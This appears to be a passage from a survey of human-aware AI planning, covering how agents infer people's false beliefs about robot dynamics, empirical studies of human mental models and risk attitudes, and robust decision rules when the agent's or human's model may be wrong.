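Researchers who hold the fourth view want the agent to find out what the human believes before it conforms or explains itself, because its assumption about that belief may be wrong. Suppose the agent in the simplified cave assumes the human sees a 10% chance of an encounter on each step beside the wumpus, but the human knows that the agent's moves never fail. If the agent conforms to the assumed belief, it will leave at once, lose 30 points and look timid to the person it is trying to satisfy. If it explains itself, it will tell them something they already know.

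How much the agent must learn about the human depends on its purpose. Explicable Policy Search lets an agent conform to the human's expectations without separating their beliefs from their wishes, but an agent trying to correct a belief or work out what the human wants it to achieve must tell the two apart.

### How a false belief can look like a preference

Suppose that the agent does not know how much the human values the coin, and the human tells it to leave at once instead of taking the direct path. Let c be the value of the coin to the human, and p the chance of an encounter they believe in for each of the three steps beside the wumpus. Leaving is at least as good for them if

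100 ≥ (200 + c)(1 − p)³ − 100

which is the same as c ≤ 200/(1 − p)³ − 200.

The agent's conclusion depends on the p it uses. In its own model p is zero, so c can be at most zero, and the human seems to have no use for the coin. If the agent instead uses the p the human believes, 0.1, the instruction is consistent with any coin value up to about 74. If the human wants the coin but fears a danger that doesn't exist, an agent using its own p would wrongly infer that they don't care about coins, and would leave coins behind even in a cave without a wumpus.

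*What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) describes a waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. A user who thinks rain could damage the robot prefers it to stay under cover in wet weather. The robot may learn that covered paths are valuable in themselves and go out of its way to use them on sunny days too.

In case B, the same mistake makes the agent more reckless. The human believes there is no risk and tells the agent to take the direct path, although the real chance of an encounter is 10% per step. An agent that assumes the human knows this will conclude that the coin is worth at least 74 to them, and may take similar risks for other coins. If it already knows the coin is worth 30, it could infer from the instruction that the human values a run ending in an encounter at 19 or more, instead of −100.

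Ratings can mislead an agent in the same way. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot grip hardwood floors. A user who doesn't know this may give it low ratings for avoiding the living room. They may even give it high ratings when it gets stuck there, if they think it cleans one room at a time.

A false belief causes this confusion only if it changes what the human chooses. Someone who believes that p is 1% would still choose the direct path over leaving, so the agent would learn nothing false from that choice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tests reward learning on simulated people who underestimate how often moves go astray. The change in their policies predicted the error in the learned reward better than the error in their beliefs did.

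In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised experiment to test whether real feedback contains such errors. They report that feedback can reflect people's beliefs about the dynamics as well as their wishes, and that standard methods can treat a misconception as a preference.

### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

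If the agent knows what the human wants, it can use their choices to infer what they believe. Suppose it knows that the coin is worth 30. A human who prefers leaving to the direct path must then believe that p is at least 4.5%. If they also prefer leaving to the detour, they must believe it is at least 9.9%. If they would take the direct path rather than leave when the coin is worth 80, they must believe it is at most about 10.6%. Together, these three choices place the human's belief between 9.9% and about 10.6%.

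*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the same idea to infer people's beliefs about dynamics from how they control a machine. These beliefs are about what the person's own commands will do, while M_R^H is about an agent that chooses its own actions, but T can represent both.

Reddy and colleagues assume that the person chooses action a in state s with probability

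π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q is the value that each action has under the dynamics the person believes in, T_H:

Q(s, a) = Σ T_H(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b)

V(s) is a smoothed version of the highest Q in that state, so the person usually chooses actions that look good to them but sometimes makes mistakes. The algorithm searches for the T_H that makes the recorded actions most likely, while penalising values of Q that do not satisfy the second equation.

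An agent normally learns dynamics by recording which state follows each action. Those records would show how the machine works but not what the person expected, so the algorithm has to infer that from the person's choice of action alone.

This assumes that the agent knows the reward in the training tasks and the machine's real dynamics, and that the person's belief stays the same throughout. It also requires several tasks with different goals, so that the same belief has to fit different choices. With only one task, the algorithm could explain every action by inferring that the person expects it to lead straight to the goal.

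Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users in a grid of 49 cells. The users were mistaken about which button moved them in which direction. The algorithm recovered their beliefs more accurately when it had data on them pursuing more goals, and when they confused the buttons in the same way in every cell. In another test, simulated users steered an object as if it had no inertia, and the algorithm identified exactly this error.

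Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed and played as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistant used this inferred belief to work out where each player expected a command to take the craft, and chose the command that would really take it there.

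Each participant played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without. They succeeded more often and crashed less often with it (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

These results are only indirect evidence that the algorithm had found the players' real beliefs, which no one could measure. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could have helped players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly. None of the experiments involved a false belief about chance, since the simulated users were wrong about directions or inertia and the game's physics are deterministic.

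### Learning the belief and the goal together

Often the agent knows neither what the human wants nor what they believe. Gong and Zhang developed a method called GeReL that learns both from the human's ratings. The agent shows the human a set of randomly generated behaviours and tries to find a reward and a belief about its dynamics that together explain the ratings.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the robot is wet. The belief consists of a separate probability distribution over next states for every state and action. From a candidate reward and belief, the agent computes the policy π that the human would expect, and predicts the rating of a behaviour with n actions as

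rating = r_max · [π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

where r_max is the highest possible rating. If the top score is 10 and the human expects two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 6. GeReL starts with an initial guess about the reward and the belief, and adjusts both to fit the actual ratings. It produces a range of plausible values for each.

Gong and Zhang tested GeReL in a simulated grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated human either believed that "up" and "down" were reversed or had all four directions mixed up. The table gives the distance Gong reports between the learned and the true reward.

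| Method | Assumption about the human's belief | Error, up and down reversed | Error, all directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | May be wrong | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | May be wrong | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| GeReL without learning the belief | Correct | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Correct | 23.3 | 28.0 |

Inverse reinforcement learning means learning a reward from behaviour, and SERD is an earlier method that estimates rewards and dynamics together. For the two methods that assumed the human's belief was correct, the estimated rewards moved in the opposite direction from the true reward. GeReL found the right pattern of high and low rewards, but its error was still about half as large as theirs.

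Gong and Zhang also ran a user study in which the belief did concern chance. A robot fetches coffee from a café. If it is raining, the robot can either get wet or use an umbrella, which makes it more likely to spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, and the researchers specified that the humanoid was less likely to spill. There were 12 usable responses for each robot.

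Before seeing any behaviour, participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill than the wheeled robot (an average of 3.58 out of 5 against 2.92, p = 0.047). They also cared more about it getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). Each participant then rated eight behaviours. From these ratings, GeReL correctly inferred both differences. The version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct inferred that they cared less about the humanoid getting wet.

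This is the clearest evidence that ignoring a false belief about chance can reverse a learned preference. But the groups were small, and the study compared only the direction of the differences, so it does not show how accurately GeReL estimates the probability a person has in mind. The researchers also chose the spill rates against which participants' beliefs were judged wrong.

GeReL keeps a separate distribution for each state and action, which is impractical in large domains. In later work, Gong used neural networks to represent the reward and the belief, and replaced ratings with comparisons between pairs of behaviours. The agent assumes that a person's preference for a behaviour depends partly on its reward and partly on how likely they think its outcomes are. It then chooses its policy using only the learned reward, so that it can pursue what the person wants without adopting their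 false belief. Gong reports that this performed better than a standard method that ignores such beliefs, but tested it only with simulated people.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In the coin example, someone who dislikes the coin and sees no danger gives the same instruction as someone who values it at 30 and believes that p is 5%. So does someone who values it at 70 and believes that p is 10%. Seeing the same choice again would not help the agent tell these people apart.

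A choice that involves the coin but no danger would help the agent learn what the human believes. If the human tells the agent to collect a coin in an empty cave, the coin must have some value to them, which makes a false belief about risk a more plausible explanation for their earlier instruction. But the agent has to assume that the coin is worth the same to them in both caves, and it may not have a safe cave available.

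Reddy and colleagues compared their method, which first learns the belief on tasks with known rewards, with a version of SERD that learned the reward and the belief at the same time. The SERD version did better than chance but much worse than their method. They relate this to a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rationally they pursue them.

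Gong argues that this proof doesn't directly apply to a false belief about dynamics, because the proof depends on being free to vary the process by which a person turns beliefs and goals into choices. Assuming that people choose nearly optimally given their beliefs removes that freedom. However, Gong accepts that different combinations of belief and reward can still explain the same behaviour.

The agent therefore needs further assumptions, and these can determine the answer. One option Gong explored is to start from the agent's own dynamics and treat the human's belief as a distortion of them. This is sensible if most people are roughly right. But in case A, an agent that strongly expects the human to be right about p will infer from the instruction to leave that the coin's value is low, which is the original mistake.

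### Asking instead of inferring

A person can sometimes tell the agent what they believe. In *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022), a robot that does not know the human's model explains its plan through a dialogue. The robot proposes its best plan, and the human can accept it, object that some step is impossible, or offer a plan they think is better. The human can also say if the robot has told them something they already knew.

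In one example, block A is on top of block B, and the robot has to put B on A. The human thinks this takes one step. The robot replies that it must be holding B first. The human then suggests picking up B and stacking it, and the robot explains that it can't pick up a block that has another on top. The human then accepts the robot's four-step plan.

The human in this example has a third false belief, about how the robot takes one block off another. The dialogue ends without revealing this belief because it doesn't affect the plan. This spares the human an unnecessary explanation, but the robot may wrongly think that their models now match, and the error could surface in a later task.

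Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 planning problems, each with six kinds of error in the human's model. Reaching agreement took one to seven rounds. The number of rounds did not closely follow the number of corrections, and in one case the robot made 41 corrections in three rounds. The slowest dialogue took over an hour, almost all of it spent computing plans.

However, a program played the human in these tests. It could find optimal plans, identify exactly why a step was impossible and absorb every correction. Ho and Tran describe an alternative in which people say only whether they accept a given plan, which is easier for them but gives the robot less information.

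Like Sarwar's method, this one works only if the human's alternative fails in the robot's model, so the robot would find nothing to correct when the human in case A proposes to leave at once. To uncover the false belief, the robot would have to ask the human directly about the risk.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) combine inference with conversation. They give an agent a second-order theory of mind, a model of what someone else thinks the agent believes. In their experiment, a person teaches the agent a rule for sorting cards by placing one card at a time, and stops when they think it has learned the rule. The person may be wrong about what the agent knows, rather than about its dynamics.

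The agent considers several models of the teacher. In some, the teacher has a bias, such as placing only typical examples and neglecting the cards that would rule out other rules. The agent gives more weight to the models that predict the teacher's actual choices. If, under these models, the teacher seems to misjudge what the agent knows, the agent says which rule the teacher seems to be teaching and names an alternative it has not yet ruled out. Otherwise, it only reports how sure it is about one part of the rule.

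Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught this agent and two others that had no model of the teacher. The other agents could also make two statements at once, either when the second-order model would have done so or at random times. After feedback with two statements, people's next cards were significantly more informative with the second-order agent than with either other agent. People also rated the second-order agent's feedback as more useful, giving it an average of 3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

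There is less evidence that it corrected people's beliefs. Participants were not significantly more confident that they understood what the agent knew, and there was no significant difference in how often they tried to stop too early or in how many cards they placed after the agent had learned the rule. Many said the agents seemed alike, and Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to bring out larger differences.

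### The cost of a question

Callaghan and colleagues had the agent make its second statement only when it detected a false belief, because constant feedback could overload the teacher. Gong tries to ask fewer questions by choosing pairs of behaviours for which the agent's own model and its current estimate of the human's belief predict the most different answers. Asking a person to compare two safe routes, for example, would reveal little about their fear of the wumpus.

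The value of an answer also depends on whether it could change the agent's plan. Suppose an agent in case A wants to conform, and considers it equally likely that the human believes p is 0 or 10%. If it leaves at once without asking, it gives up 30 points unnecessarily half the time. The question is therefore worth asking if the time and attention it takes from the human are worth less than 15 points. If the coin were worth only 2 points, the question would be worth 1. Asking whether the human believes p is 10% or 20% would be worth nothing to this agent, since a person with either belief would expect it to leave at once.

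## Do people judge agents as the theory assumes?

Asking about a human's belief is useful only if the human has one to report and it shapes what they expect the agent to do. The methods described so far assume both. In most of their tests, both were true by design, because the researchers specified the human's beliefs or had a program play the human.

### Judging a route on the wrong map

The 2018 follow-up *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* tested the assumptions on people in two experiments with the search robot and its commander. The commander's old map and the robot's current one differ in where rubble blocks the way.

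In the first experiment, participants played the robot. They saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to the commander's faulty map. They marked corrections on the faulty map to convince the commander that the plan would work and that no better one existed. Each participant did this for 12 plans. The analysis covers 22 people and excludes five who misunderstood the instructions.

Twelve of the 22 participants could explain as much as they liked, and they mostly corrected every difference between the maps. The researchers suggest this was because the maps differed little and there was no time limit. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can therefore find the short explanation a planner would give, but they may not choose it without a reason to be brief.

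Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the plan's cost with that of particular routes the commander might prefer, a comparison that model reconciliation leaves to the listener. Others left out a correction that the commander could infer by watching the robot. For example, if the robot drives through a corridor, the commander can see that no rubble blocks it.

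In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander in the game that Chakraborti and colleagues also used to study the balance between explaining and conforming. Among participants who asked for an explanation, some received a complete one and others received one that covered only the actions in the plan. The second kind showed that the plan would work, but not always that it was the best. Participants usually judged the plan correctly with either kind. Most found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But every participant could ask for explanations, so we can't tell how much of the growth in trust came from the explanations and how much from playing the game.

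Players tended to ask for fewer explanations when the plan was optimal on their own map, which fits the rational observer assumption. They still asked for some explanations of such plans, which the scoring can explain. A wrong answer scored 70 points less than a right one, while asking for an explanation lost players 5 points. Asking for an explanation that would settle the matter therefore raised their expected score whenever the chance of being wrong was above about 7%. A request in this game thus indicates a little doubt, which is much weaker than surprise. Players also fell into two clusters, one of which was much more willing to ask than the other.

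The researchers gave participants a belief in the form of a map, warned them that the robot's map might differ, and asked them whether a route was optimal. Under those conditions, people can apply the standard that the theory attributes to them. The experiment doesn't show that they do so unprompted when they watch a robot. It also involved no chance, because a passage was either open or blocked.

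### What hospital staff believed about their robot

People who work with a real robot have to form their own model of it. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who shared a rehabilitation unit with a robot for five weeks. The robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent an alarm to staff phones if it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open.

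The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after it finds a closed door and how it recognises a standing person. They also rated how sure they were of each answer. Gebellí and colleagues converted accuracy and confidence to a scale from 0 to 1. Each question had five options, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.2.

Nineteen people answered the questions both before and after an introductory tutorial:

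| | Before tutorial | After tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, topics the tutorial covered | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Confidence, topics the tutorial covered | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy, other topics | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Confidence, other topics | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial made people more confident even about topics it left out, but the small rise in their accuracy on those topics was not significant.

Using the robot had a similar effect. Staff who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app were more confident (a correlation of 0.30) but less accurate (−0.40) about features they had no way of learning about. For features they could learn about, confidence rose strongly with use (0.62), but accuracy did not change significantly (0.10). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot did not always behave as people intuitively expected, and that nothing corrected their assumptions. The correlations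 are less certain than they look because the 67 questionnaires include repeated answers from the same people. The staff who used the app most may also have differed from the others at the start.

These results give less reason to expect that a false belief will fade as people get used to an agent. They also point to a problem for an agent that asks people what they believe, since a confident answer may be no more accurate than a hesitant one. Many staff who rated their understanding as moderate said they had guessed, so some of them may have formed a belief only when asked.

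Gebellí and colleagues report how accurate the answers were, but not whether each person gave the same answer from week to week, so the study does not show how stable the beliefs were. Its questions covered the robot's sensors and routines, but not how often an action fails.

### Which actions surprise people

According to the theory, an agent surprises people when it departs from the best plan in M_R^H. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 people from universities about a household robot that did unexpected things. Participants saw a picture of a kitchen and read short scenarios. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it opens the dishwasher first because it can't open the door while holding anything. A user who doesn't know this has a false belief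 about the robot's dynamics and would expect it to collect the cups first.

Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3. If the ratings entered the regression as numbers from 1 to 5, its estimates imply that a person who was not surprised at all would still want an explanation about 42% of the time. The commanders in the search-and-rescue game also asked about some routes that were optimal on their own map. An agent that treated every request for an explanation as evidence of a false belief would therefore often be wrong.

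Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for each action. They found it most useful to be told the circumstance that had led the robot to act as it did, rating this kind 4.38 out of 5 on average. Adding a redundant action lowered the average to 4.06, and a longer account of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that gave only the action or the overall goal scored below 1.6. This supports the idea behind minimally complete explanations, that people want the missing fact and little else. But Wang and colleagues did not measure what participants believed before they read about the action, so they could not check whether the best explanation corrected a false belief.

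For their own robot, Wang and colleagues use an account of expectation that doesn't require an optimal plan. The robot keeps a list of the actions that people expect to follow each action, such as going through a door after opening it. It explains any action that isn't on the list, then adds it. This assumes that people expect what usually happens. If this is right, someone in the cave example who had always seen the agent leave at once might be surprised by the direct path even if they knew it was safe, while the rational observer would not be. The survey didn't test which account describes people better.

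Surprise can also depend on how the agent presents an action. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* (Ngo, 2024) describes an earlier online experiment by Han and colleagues in which a robot failed to hand over a cup because the cup was out of reach. People found the robot's behaviour more unexpected when it gave no sign of the problem than when it looked at the cup, and even more unexpected when it shook its head. The robot had the same reach each time, so its physical limits alone cannot explain the difference.

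Ngo's own experiment took place in person, with a robot that moved blocks onto a tray. Some blocks were too far away or too large. In other trials, the robot lost its grip or tried to pick up a block that wasn't there. It explained these failures by looking at the spot, moving its arm, projecting an image or speaking. People found speech most like what a human would do, while projected images worked about as well as gestures. A lost grip is the closest of these failures to a chance event, but Ngo varied how the robot explained it and didn't try to change how likely people thought it was.

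### Rejecting a plan with the right probability in mind

The rational observer also has to multiply each probability by what is at stake. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and certain amounts of money, and worked out which certain amount each student considered equivalent to each gamble. A 10% chance of losing $50 costs $5 on average, but the median student considered it as bad as losing $8 for certain.

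Prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman had developed to describe how people really choose under risk, explains this with a weighting function. People act as if they replace a probability p with a decision weight w(p). For losses, Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimate for losses was 0.69, which gives these weights:

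| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

People therefore give too much weight to unlikely losses and too little to likely ones. This weighting differs from a false belief, because the students saw the exact probabilities on the screen.

Suppose the agent in the simplified cave can only take the direct path or leave at once. The human knows that the chance of an encounter is 3% on each of the three dangerous steps, which makes 8.7% for the path as a whole. The expected return is 109.9 for the direct path and 100 for leaving, so a rational observer would expect the agent to take the path.

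A person with the median weighting gives the 8.7% a weight of about 15.7%. If survival receives the remaining weight and the points keep their face value, the direct path is worth

130 − 230 × 0.157 ≈ 93.9

This person would rather the agent left. In prospect theory, people also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by a factor of about 2.25 in the same experiment, which would make the direct path look even worse.

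M_R and M_R^H are identical in this example, so the human has no false belief to correct. A planner that assumes a rational observer would rate the direct path as fully explicable and offer no explanation. But the human would accept that path only if they thought the risk per step was below about 2.2%, so the agent could persuade them with numbers only by understating the risk. It could instead take the path the human expects and lose 9.9 points per run on average. Whether the human is making a mistake depends on whether average return is the right standard for a choice that occasionally ends in disaster.

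Weighting also affects how far a false belief needs correcting. In case A, a rational observer who learns that the chance per step is 1% prefers the direct path to the detour. An observer with the median weights slightly prefers the detour, at about 113 against 112. Telling the human that the agent never fails would work better, because a probability of zero has a weight of zero. But Tversky and Kahneman warn that their function is unreliable for very small probabilities, which people may greatly overweight or ignore. Someone who ignores a small real risk behaves like the human in case B, even if they could state the risk correctly.

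A path's value to the human also depends on whether they weight the risk of the whole path or of each step. If they weighted each 3% risk separately, the three steps together would feel like a 22% chance of an encounter, and the direct path would be worth only about 79. Tversky and Kahneman studied single gambles, so their results do not show which calculation applies to a robot's path.

Some people also differ greatly from the median. For unlikely losses, the 25 students avoided the gamble in 80% of their choices overall, but two of them took it 80% of the time. An agent that assumed the median weighting for everyone would misjudge people like these two.

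### Robots that allow for people's attitudes to risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested whether a robot can predict people better by accounting for probability weighting. Thirty people online imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They could stop and pay a fine for returning the car late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket for running a red light. The chance that the light would turn red was either 95% or 5%. Depending on the question, participants learned the exact chance, read how often the light had turned red for earlier cars, or received no figure.

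Most people stopped in every version, though stopping was the better choice on average when the risk was 95% and the worse one when it was 5%. Participants who were told that the risk was 5% did not have to estimate it, so unless they disbelieved the figure, most of them turned down the better option with the right probability in mind. In other questions, where one option was much better, people chose it 93% of the time. Attitudes to risk therefore seem to matter most when the expected returns are close, as they are for the direct path and for leaving in the example above.

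Kwon and colleagues then fitted two models to the drivers' choices. The first was the usual model of a noisily rational person, who makes random errors but is always most likely to choose the option with the higher expected reward. This model can never predict that a majority will choose the worse of two options. The second used prospect theory's weighting function and unequal treatment of gains and losses. It predicted the choices much better than the first when the risk was 5% and about as well when it was 95%.

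A second task involved building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower. Ten others built towers with the robot in a laboratory and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot used the model based on prospect theory, it correctly predicted this choice and reached for a cup other than the one the person wanted. The pairs finished sooner, and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance.

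The cup task is weaker evidence for prospect theory than it appears. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, so people who chose the stable one gave up only one point on average. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates would predict the opposite choice, because people usually overweight a 20% chance of a gain. With those estimates, the unstable tower has a value of about 15.7 and the stable one about 14.0. The model matched the choices only because Kwon and colleagues fitted its parameters to them, and they acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce. The evidence that people depart from expected return is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular curve that a planner might use to predict how they depart from it.

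In both tasks, people also chose for themselves, whereas explicability concerns what they expect of an agent. Someone might avoid a 9% risk themselves but expect a machine to choose the option with the best average outcome. They would then expect the machine to take the direct path and still object to it. Hanni and colleagues' measure cannot represent this person because it captures only how strongly the human expects a policy, not whether they would accept it.

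Zhao (2026), in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, found that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgements of when someone needs to intervene. Such a mismatch could arise because people have a false belief about the robot, weigh the same risk differently, or care about different outcomes. Explaining the robot's dynamics would address only the false belief.

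None of these studies isolates a false belief about how much an agent's actions depend on chance. Gong and Zhang's coffee robot study comes closest, since participants had different expectations about how likely each robot was to spill. But those robots also had different bodies, so appearance and belief varied together. In a cleaner experiment, everyone would see the same robot take the same route beside a hazard. Researchers would tell one group that the robot's moves never fail and another that one in ten fails. They would check that each group believed what it was told, then ask separately which route participants expected and which they would accept.

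## Whose estimate of the risk should decide?

In an experiment, researchers can fix how often a robot's moves fail, so they know which participants hold a false belief. Outside the laboratory there are only estimates, and the agent's model, M_R, is one of them. Hanni and colleagues nevertheless describe the dynamics in M_R as the true ones, and they use that model to compute their safety bound, the lowest return an acceptable policy can have.

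Specialists in planning under uncertainty are more cautious about trusting the planner's model. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call it restrictive to assume that a planner knows the transition probabilities exactly. Engineers often estimate these probabilities from limited data. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) warn that a plan that ignores the uncertainty in these estimates can perform much worse than expected. They give the example of a medical model built from many patients' records. It describes the average response to a treatment, but a particular patient may respond differently.

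An engineer might test the agent in the simplified cave for 20 steps beside the wumpus, see no encounter and set p to zero. If p were 0.1, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no encounter in 20 steps. The human may also know of a hazard that the tests missed, such as a stretch of floor that becomes slippery when wet.

### A safety bound computed in the wrong model

In case A, the agent's model has p = 0, the human believes p = 0.1, and the agent is right. If the human is right instead, the agent's model is still the same, so the agent behaves as it does in case A. The table shows what happens when the agent conforms within a safety bound.

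| δ | Plans that pass in the agent's model | Plan the agent takes | Real return | Real chance of an encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Direct path | Direct path | 67.7 | 27% |
| 0.90 | Direct path, detour | Detour | 99.8 | 10% |
| 0.75 | All three | Leave at once | 100 | 0 |

At δ = 0.95, an acceptable plan must return at least 123.5. The detour returns 122 in the agent's model, so only the direct path is acceptable. Without the bound, the agent would have left at once, as the human expected, and been safe. The bound therefore makes the agent act on its error, and a designer who tightens it for safety increases the danger.

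Separate limits on risk and task return do less harm here. With the limits used earlier, at most a 5% chance of an encounter and a task return of at least 90, the agent still leaves at once. But the safety limit has no effect, because every plan is risk-free in the agent's model. If the designer raised the minimum task return to 110, the agent would take the detour and exceed the 5% limit without detecting it.

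An agent that wrongly assumes its moves always succeed could make things worse by explaining itself. A human who believed the explanation would give up a correct belief and stop objecting to a dangerous plan.

The opposite error does less harm in this example. If the agent's model has p = 0.1 but the human correctly believes that p is zero, the agent, with δ = 0.95, takes the detour. It earns 122 instead of 130 and is never in danger.

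The two-model setting also doesn't separately represent what the human knows about the world, since M_R^H is only what the human believes the agent's model to be. Someone who knows that the floor is slippery and that the agent's model omits this would expect the agent to take the direct path. That path would be fully explicable, but the person would still want to stop the agent from taking it. The calculations below assume that the human's own estimate of the risk matches the one in M_R^H.

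### Choosing a plan when either model may be right

Researchers in robust decision-making let the planner work with a set of models, any of which may be correct. In the cave, the set could contain the agent's model and the human's. Three rules for choosing a plan then give different results:

| Plan | Return if p = 0 | Return if p = 0.1 | Lower of the two | Largest regret | Average with equal weights |
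|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 130 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 98.8 |
| Detour | 122 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 8 | 110.9 |
| Leave at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 |

The worst-case rule judges each policy by its return in whichever model is worst for it, and chooses the policy for which this figure is highest. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to the field, states the problem as

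max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

where 𝒫 is the set of possible dynamics and R(π, P) is the return of policy π under dynamics P. Rigter and colleagues credit methods for solving it to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who both published in 2005.

In the cave, the worst-case rule selects leaving at once. Compared with the detour, this gains 0.2 points if the human is right and loses 22 if the agent is right. Rigter and colleagues object that the rule often produces overly conservative policies, which do badly in most possible situations. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers a partial remedy, in which the agent picks, among policies that are equally good in the worst case, one that also does well in other models. If the human believed p was 22/222, or about 9.9%, the detour and leaving at once would tie at 100 in the worst case, and the agent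 would take the detour. At 10% there is no tie, so the remedy doesn't change the agent's choice.

Planners often make the rule even more cautious so that they can compute it. Grand-Clément shows that for some sets of models, even finding the worst-case return of a single policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The problem becomes manageable if the planner treats the uncertainty in each state as independent of the others. However, if a route crosses two stretches of floor and exactly one is slippery, a planner that treats them independently will plan as if both were. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) criticises this assumption as potentially very conservative and proposes models in which common factors link the states.

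Regret is the difference between a policy's return in a model and the best return possible in that model. The regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. Rigter and colleagues trace the rule to 2009 papers by Xu and Mannor and by Regan and Boutilier. In the cave, the rule selects the detour, which is never more than 8 points below the best plan.

Rigter and colleagues note that an agent may have to choose at random to minimise its largest regret. If the agent took the direct path on about 19% of runs and the detour on the rest, its largest regret would fall from 8 to 6.4. But if the human is right, its chance of an encounter would rise from 10% to about 13%. The human might also struggle to accept an agent taking the most dangerous route about one time in five to limit its regret.

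The credence rule weights each model by how likely the agent thinks it is to be correct, and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average return. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) applies this rule to a finite set of models. If w is the probability that the human is right, the direct path has an expected return of 130 − 62.3w and the detour 122 − 22.2w. The agent should therefore take the detour when w is between about 20% and 99%, and leave at once when w is higher.

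Hanni and colleagues object that maximising a weighted sum over several models can breach the safety bound, as it does here, where the detour fails the bound in the agent's model at δ = 0.95. But the breach is a fault only if the agent's model is right. A designer could instead require a plan to meet the bound in both models. Only the detour does so at δ = 0.9, and no plan does at δ = 0.95, because the direct path fails in the human's model and the other two fail in the agent's.

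The rules also differ in how they treat an extreme fear. Suppose the human believes that p is 0.5. In the human's model, the direct path would then be worth −71 and the detour 11, so both the worst-case rule and the regret rule select leaving. Neither rule accounts for how likely the human is to be right. Under the credence rule, an agent that gave this fear a 5% chance of being right would still take the direct path.

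The weights that the credence rule needs are hard to find. According to *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, earlier work either assumed that the decision maker had accurate weights or weighted every model equally. The human's confidence is a poor guide, since the hospital staff who used their robot most became more confident about it without becoming more accurate. The agent's confidence is also a poor guide if an engineer simply set p to zero.

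An agent can sometimes learn which model is right as it acts. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one model only the first action leads to a reward, and in the other only the second does. An agent that cannot adapt does best in the worst case by choosing at random every time, which earns half the available reward. An agent that can adapt chooses at random once, learns from the result which action is better, and earns the full reward from the second round onwards.

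Learning is slower and more dangerous in the cave. An agent that starts with equal credence in the two models takes the detour, which has one dangerous step. It switches to the direct path only when its credence in the human's model falls below 20%, which takes 14 safe detours. If the human is right, the agent has a 77% chance of meeting the wumpus during those 14 detours. An agent that always left at once would avoid that danger but would never learn which model was right.

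### Deferring to a human who may be wrong

The agent could also let the human decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice with a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good the action is.

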